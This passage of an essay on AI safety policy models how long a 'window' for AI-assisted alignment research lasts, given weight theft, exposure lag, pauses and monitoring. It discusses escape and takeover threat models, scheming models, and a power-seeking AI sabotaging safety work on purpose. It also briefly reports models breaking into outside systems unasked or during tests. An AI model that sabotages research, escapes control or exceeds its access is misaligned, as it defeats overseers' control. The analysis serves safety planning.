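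California's rule on reporting incidents is also narrower than the definition of risk. Theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and kept it quietly for a year, the theft alone wouldn't qualify, and a report prompted by later deaths or injuries would come too late for the first victims.

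### When a rival has a similar model

None of these rules would count a company's model as dangerous because a rival had built an equivalent, but a rival's model can lighten the company's own duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all leave themselves room to consider competitors when deciding on safeguards. They are more careful about the baseline for measuring ability. OpenAI's baseline for biology stays fixed at 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a fixed baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

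The European Code goes further than the companies by exempting signatories from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable up to a point, but a closed model could be weaker overall than GLM-5.3 and still be better at designing viruses. An exemption based on overall ability would leave that model's weights underprotected. Each strong open release also extends the exemption to more closed models, including other companies' models.

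California takes the opposite approach for information. A developer isn't responsible for a risk that comes from facts people could easily find in "a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore point to a library book that contains the same instructions, but not to competitors' chatbots, however many of them provide those instructions.

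## How each definition lengthens or shortens the window for alignment research

Most of the rules in these policies and laws require better safeguards, but OpenAI's Critical level can also require the company to pause work. The timing of a pause matters if we hope to have AI do much of the alignment research. If it comes too early, researchers have only weak AIs to help them, and if it comes too late, a dangerous model may already have escaped. The window for alignment research lies between these points, and its length depends on what counts as dangerous.

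### A formula for the window

Imagine a leading developer whose models improve at a steady rate. Four quantities matter:

- *U* is the time when its models become useful enough to help greatly with alignment research.
- *W* is the time when they become catastrophically dangerous in the worst plausible use.
- *D* is the time when they become catastrophically dangerous even under the planned restrictions.
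- *L* is the exposure lag, the time until somebody else has an unrestricted copy or equivalent.

Assume that *W* comes no later than *D*, since taking away a model's restrictions rarely makes it safer. The window opens at *U*. It closes when the developer's own deployment becomes dangerous, or when somebody else has an unrestricted version of a model that has reached *W*, whichever happens first:

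window = min(*D*, *W* + *L*) − *U*

If the answer is negative, there is no window.

Setting *L* to zero gives *W* − *U*, the worst-use test, which treats every model as if a copy were already out. If *L* is at least as long as the gap between *W* and *D*, the formula gives *D* − *U*, the planned-deployment test. That answer is right only if no copy or equivalent gets out before the model would be dangerous anyway.

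To use the formula, we need a rate of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that models become useful (*U*) at month 0, reach *W* after one doubling (month 3.6) and reach *D* after four (month 14.4). The best public models now manage tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If that were the useful level, *W* would come at 54 hours and *D* at 432 hours, or almost 11 working weeks. Nobody knows the real spacing, and *W* could come before *U*, so the table also gives the results if *W* comes 3.6 months before *U*.

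| Exposure lag | Window if *W* comes 3.6 months after *U* | Window if *W* comes 3.6 months before *U* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3.6 months | None |
| 6 months | 9.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |

If *W* comes after *U*, the planned-deployment test gives a window four times as long as the worst-use test. A six-month lag, roughly how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, gives a window about halfway between the two. If *W* comes before *U*, the worst-use test leaves no time, and a six-month lag leaves about ten weeks.

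The lag can take a range of values. If thieves have a 3% chance of success each month, and nothing else can expose the model, the developer has a 72% chance of keeping its weights for the 10.8 months between *W* and *D*. The average window is then 12.8 months. But a thief who keeps quiet could end the window without the developer noticing.

METR's doubling time is fairly reliable for METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them all by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would put the window's dates off by about 4.3 months, which is longer than the window itself under the worst-use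 test. A developer could therefore be right about the length of its window and still expect it to open soon when it had already closed.

### Pauses, changing speed and unequal harms

The formula leaves out pauses. Suppose developers pause for 12 months and the lag is six months. The benefit depends on who joins the pause, when it starts, and where the exposure comes from. The exposure could come from a rival that is six months behind and publishes its weights, or from a thief who needs six months to steal a model after it reaches *W*.

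| Months from *U* until the window closes | Rival six months behind | Thief who needs six months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Only the leader pauses, from month 3 | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| Everybody pauses, from month 3 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Everybody pauses, from month 5 | 21.6 | 9.6 |

A leader that pauses alone doesn't slow its rival, unless the rival relies on distilling the leader's models. The leader gets the same window as before, with weaker AIs to help it. A pause by everyone stops the rival too, but if it starts after month 3.6, the dangerous weights already exist and the thief can keep trying to steal them. Someone using only the planned-deployment test would conclude that a pause could start any time before month 14.4. If theft is the main worry, the pause has to begin before *W*.

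The speed of progress could also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that abilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

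The 3.6-month doubling time probably reflects some of this already. If doublings later took 1.8 months, *W* would come at month 1.8 and *D* at month 7.2. With no lag, the window would shrink to 1.8 months. With a thief who needs six months, it would be 7.2 months, because the developer's own deployment would become dangerous before the thief succeeded. Faster progress therefore shortens the window in both cases and makes a slow thief matter less.

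Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that METR's findings could support. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, which Davidson thinks is pretty clear. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. This requires that better models supply more research labour, that the extra labour is useful without a matching increase in computing power, and that the research produces still better models. Davidson rules out the strictest bottleneck theories because progress has already doubled in speed without running short of computing power, but a shortage could still slow research later. If progress does accelerate so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, *D* comes at month 10.6 instead of 14.4.

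The harms at *W* and *D* may also differ greatly in size. A leaked model that has just reached *W* might help a small group kill thousands of people, whereas at *D* the developer's own AIs might be able to take over. Under the formula, both are equally good reasons to close the window. But switching off the original model won't retrieve a leaked copy, and the original is as safe to use for alignment research as it was before the leak. So *W* + *L* is when a dangerous model is first at large, which isn't necessarily when a developer should stop its research.

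### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

Some people think there will be no window for alignment research. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that by the time AIs can radically improve safety, they can also disempower humanity despite everyone's countermeasures. In a note, he credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with the point that the ability to disempower humanity might even come first.

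There is a good argument for this view. Alignment research is largely about how AIs think, what they want, and how people can oversee them. An AI that is better at this research than the best human experts can probably work out what it wants and where its overseers aren't looking. It could also help design a more capable successor. Carlsmith reports that, at least in early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought people should first enhance human intelligence and leave technical alignment to the enhanced humans. That would take a long time, so it would probably also require a long global pause.

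The argument is strongest against handing all alignment research to AIs. An AI that can't replace the best researchers may still be able to run their experiments, check their code and look for mistakes while people and other AIs monitor it. Carlsmith notes that usefulness comes in degrees, and that the window may open at different times for different kinds of safety work. For example, AIs might be good enough to help rival developers reach an agreement before they are good enough to do alignment research well. The date *U* therefore differs by task, and has already passed for some tasks.

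METR's latest tests suggest that the window for alignment research hasn't closed for tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has made models better at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it's harder to use for tasks where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

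This is a reason to expect *W* before *U* for the conceptual part of alignment research. Hacking is easy to check, since an attack either gets in or doesn't, so developers can train AI to hack the same way they train it to code. Astra's Critical rating fits this pattern. But empirical alignment research is also partly checkable, so AI may help with that much sooner. METR's result covers only a few kinds of judgement, which its own staff assessed.

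In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how much AI can do in real research. Naam compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the companies and METR may not be measuring the same kind of task. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would put *U* about 18 months later than the benchmarks suggest.

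If Naam is right, danger might come later as well, because real computer networks are also messier than tests. However, models broke into real companies' systems several times in 2026 without being asked, while METR's staff couldn't use any of the evaluations that AI designed. On this limited evidence, hacking ability carries over to the real world better than research ability.

Some researchers want to bring *U* forward by training AIs in the skills that alignment research lacks, such as philosophy and reasoning about questions with no clear answer. But research on making AI more capable lacks the same skills, so the training could speed that up too. If it brings *U* forward by three months and *W* and *D* by two, the window grows by a month. But there are two fewer months for any safety work that AI can't speed up, perhaps including the political work of arranging a pause.

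### A window too short to use

Carlsmith also worries that AI will pass through the window so quickly that the window hardly matters. Developers might also fail to spend enough on safety then, or be unable to get good work out of the AIs. They may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad, and a power-seeking AI might do the safety work badly on purpose. Even without such problems, preparation takes up a larger share of a short window. If a developer needs three months to set up its AI researchers and check their work, that uses over 80% of a 3.6-month window but less than a third of a 9.6-month one.

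Theft can also make developers hurry. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that if others can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't give safety much priority without risking being overtaken. A developer with a nine-month lead could spend that time mostly on alignment research and still be first, but it loses the lead if its rival steals the model on the day it is finished. Theft then shortens the window both by making *L* small and by giving the leader a reason to rush towards *D*.

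This argument depends on how much computing power the thief has. Suppose the leader has three times as much as the thief, and progress depends only on how much each uses to improve its models. After the theft they start at the same level, but the leader can use up to two-thirds of its computing power for safety without falling behind. If the thief is a state with data centres as large as the leader's, the leader can't use any for safety without falling behind, unless the state does the same.

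Stein-Perlman thinks it is much easier to imagine developers putting safety first if they have SL5 security, but doesn't think even a careful company should build it alone. The work would slow the company down while less careful rivals caught up, so it could lose the lead that the security was meant to protect. Stein-Perlman suggests that a company that finds SL5 too burdensome should keep its security well ahead of its competitors' and be ready to prove it. He also suggests that it say publicly that rushing has led to poor security, and try to get other companies to improve at the same time.

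John Wentworth, a researcher who objected to Carlsmith's simple picture in a comment, asked whose danger line counts, since every developer has its own. He also pointed out that what a company could handle safely if it did everything right may be very different from what it would manage in practice.

Carlsmith replied that he had tried more detailed versions but chose to keep the simple one. A simple version is reasonable for introducing an idea, but estimating how long the window lasts requires answering Wentworth's question.

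The exposure lag *L* partly accounts for rivals, because it includes replication. If a rival publishes an equivalent model 2.5 months after the leader reaches *W*, the leader's lag is 2.5 months, however good its security is. But *L* doesn't cover a rival that keeps its model private and supervises it badly. Suppose a rival reaches *W* at month 5.6, two months after the leader, and monitors its model so poorly that its own deployment becomes dangerous one doubling later, at month 9.2. The leader's deployment stays safe until month 14.4, but the world's window closes at month 9.2. To find the world's window, we have to calculate the closing time for every developer and take the earliest.

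### Widening the window

Developers and governments can try to delay the closing date, but a measure helps only if it delays whichever event comes first. With a six-month lag, the window in the main example closes at month 9.6 because of an escaped or equivalent model. Better monitoring inside the laboratory might delay *D* from month 14.4 to month 20, but this would not lengthen the window. If more secure software around the world delayed *W* by two months, the window would be two months longer. Security that added two months to *L* would have the same effect if theft determines *L*. Someone who uses only the planned-deployment test would see a benefit from the monitoring but none from the protection against theft.

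AIs can do some of this work themselves. Carlsmith suggests that they could find and fix security flaws, watch for rogue AIs, and develop vaccines and disease tests faster. If AIs begin this before *W*, they may postpone it. One commenter noted that most of the uses in Carlsmith's essay restrict what AIs can do, and very few change what AIs want. Carlsmith doubts that restrictions alone will be enough for superintelligent AIs. He expects that people who build such AIs will eventually have to rely on the AIs' motives, which he calls a much scarier position. Alignment research could continue after *D*, but only if people had already made enough progress to trust the AIs doing it.

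The other way to widen the window is to hold back progress. If developers can manage only one long pause, Carlsmith thinks there is a case for taking it inside the window, when AIs are good enough to make use of the time. He also gives reasons to begin earlier. A first pause might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have practice and some of the necessary institutions. People also have good reason to be sceptical of a developer that moves quickly towards the danger and promises to stop at the last moment.

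### The lasting value of weaker AIs

If weaker AIs stay useful for safety research, we lose less by stopping early. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, gives several reasons to think they will. He mostly accepts that research on today's AIs is worth less than research on the more capable ones people worry about, but thinks this view is incomplete.

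One reason is that developers may not be able to build much stronger models while remaining confident that they aren't scheming. The best models they can trust to monitor the stronger ones might then be fairly weak. Greenblatt expects trusted models to improve a lot, but thinks it plausible that they won't, especially if progress is fast.

Some experiments also need a model that researchers can trust. To test a method for detecting misalignment, for instance, they might train a model to misbehave subtly, then see whether the method can distinguish it from the original. The comparison is worthless if the original was already misaligned. Researchers can also measure how an ability grows with model size. If it stops growing in the larger models, those models may be hiding what they can do, but researchers need to trust the smaller models to know how much growth to expect.

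Weaker models are also cheaper. When AIs do most of the research, computing power may become scarcer than labour. Greenblatt imagines an experiment that takes a million runs of a frontier model, plus a thousand runs by the AI researcher that sets it up. Now suppose the AI researcher works ten times as hard to find an equally informative experiment on a model that costs a hundredth as much to run. Counting in frontier runs, the costs are

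1,000,000 + 1,000 = 1,001,000 for the original experiment

1,000,000 ÷ 100 + 10,000 = 20,000 for the smaller one

so the smaller experiment costs about a fiftieth as much. Greenblatt admits that real trade-offs won't be this tidy, and that researchers may not recover all the value of the large experiment.

This is a good reason not to treat old models as worthless, but it doesn't show that weak AIs can do the research. In the example, the weak model is only the subject of the experiment, and a much more capable AI uses 10,000 runs to design it. A developer that stopped before *U* would have plenty of models to study and monitor with, but too few capable researchers. It could still prepare methods and test environments for later AIs, which Greenblatt also recommends.

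### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's pause gives some idea of how disruptive it is when a model's abilities trigger a stop. The first announcement, on 7 August, covered only internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing down one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities.

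On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because it first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

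Two weeks is only about an eighth of METR's doubling time, so even if all progress had stopped, the tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at the end would have been less than a tenth shorter than without the pause. The delay to the largest run may have slowed progress more, and OpenAI says the security work in general caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

Monitoring continually uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much as the model use it covers, which leaves five-sixths of a fixed supply for the work itself. If progress slowed in proportion, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 to about 4.3 months, and *D* would move from month 14.4 to month 17.3. The real effect is probably smaller, because not all research involves the model use that OpenAI monitors this way. Still, monitoring could lengthen the window slightly even if it never caught anything.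 The AIs doing alignment research would also slow down, since OpenAI has to monitor them too. False alarms can also slow work, because OpenAI expects staff to pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. This is the right order for using the window, because alignment research can resume while some work on new abilities is still on hold. But it also suggests that the pause had interrupted some alignment research. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the amount, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether a capability trigger helps or hinders alignment research.

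OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for the pause, so the capability trigger may account for only part of it. The pause was short partly because OpenAI could build what it needed, mainly better isolation and monitoring, in a few weeks. A trigger that required security against a leading state might stop work for years.

No other leading developer joined OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. That view seems too confident, because Claude models had also broken into outside systems during tests, although those tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards. The pause therefore probably did little to lengthen the window for alignment research worldwide, though it gave OpenAI time to make its own research safer.

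### Stopping too early or too late

A developer that relies on only one of the tests will usually stop at the wrong time. In the main example, the worst-use test closes the window at month 3.6 and the planned-deployment test at month 14.4, whatever the actual lag is. The size of each mistake depends on the lag:

| Actual lag | Window actually closes | Worst-use test stops too early by | Planned-deployment test continues too long by |
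|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Month 3.6 | 0 months | 10.8 months |
| 2 months | Month 5.6 | 2 months | 8.8 months |
| 6 months | Month 9.6 | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| 12 months | Month 14.4 | 10.8 months | 0 months |

Stopping a month too early may do less harm than continuing a month too long, because a developer can restart its work but nobody can recall a model that has escaped. This favours caution when the lag is uncertain. But if a developer stops early, less careful rivals may carry on, and it may use up its only chance of a long pause while its AIs are still too weak to make much use of the time.

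Suppose a developer can pause only once, for 12 months. Its AIs could do as much alignment research as three human teams if it pauses now, or as six if it waits for one more doubling. Waiting adds a 10% chance that a dangerous model escapes, and an escaped model causes a catastrophe 20% of the time, which adds 2 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that misaligned AI would otherwise have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe later. Waiting then reduces total risk if the extra research cuts that chance by a quarter (5 points), but increases it if the research cuts the chance by only a twentieth (1 point).

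Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the extra research helps, which may be even harder to estimate than the chance of escape. METR's results are a reason to doubt the benefit where the research depends on judgement, since six teams' worth of evaluations is no better than three if nobody can use them. The case for waiting is stronger for experiments whose results people can check, provided the developer can keep the stronger model from escaping in the meantime.
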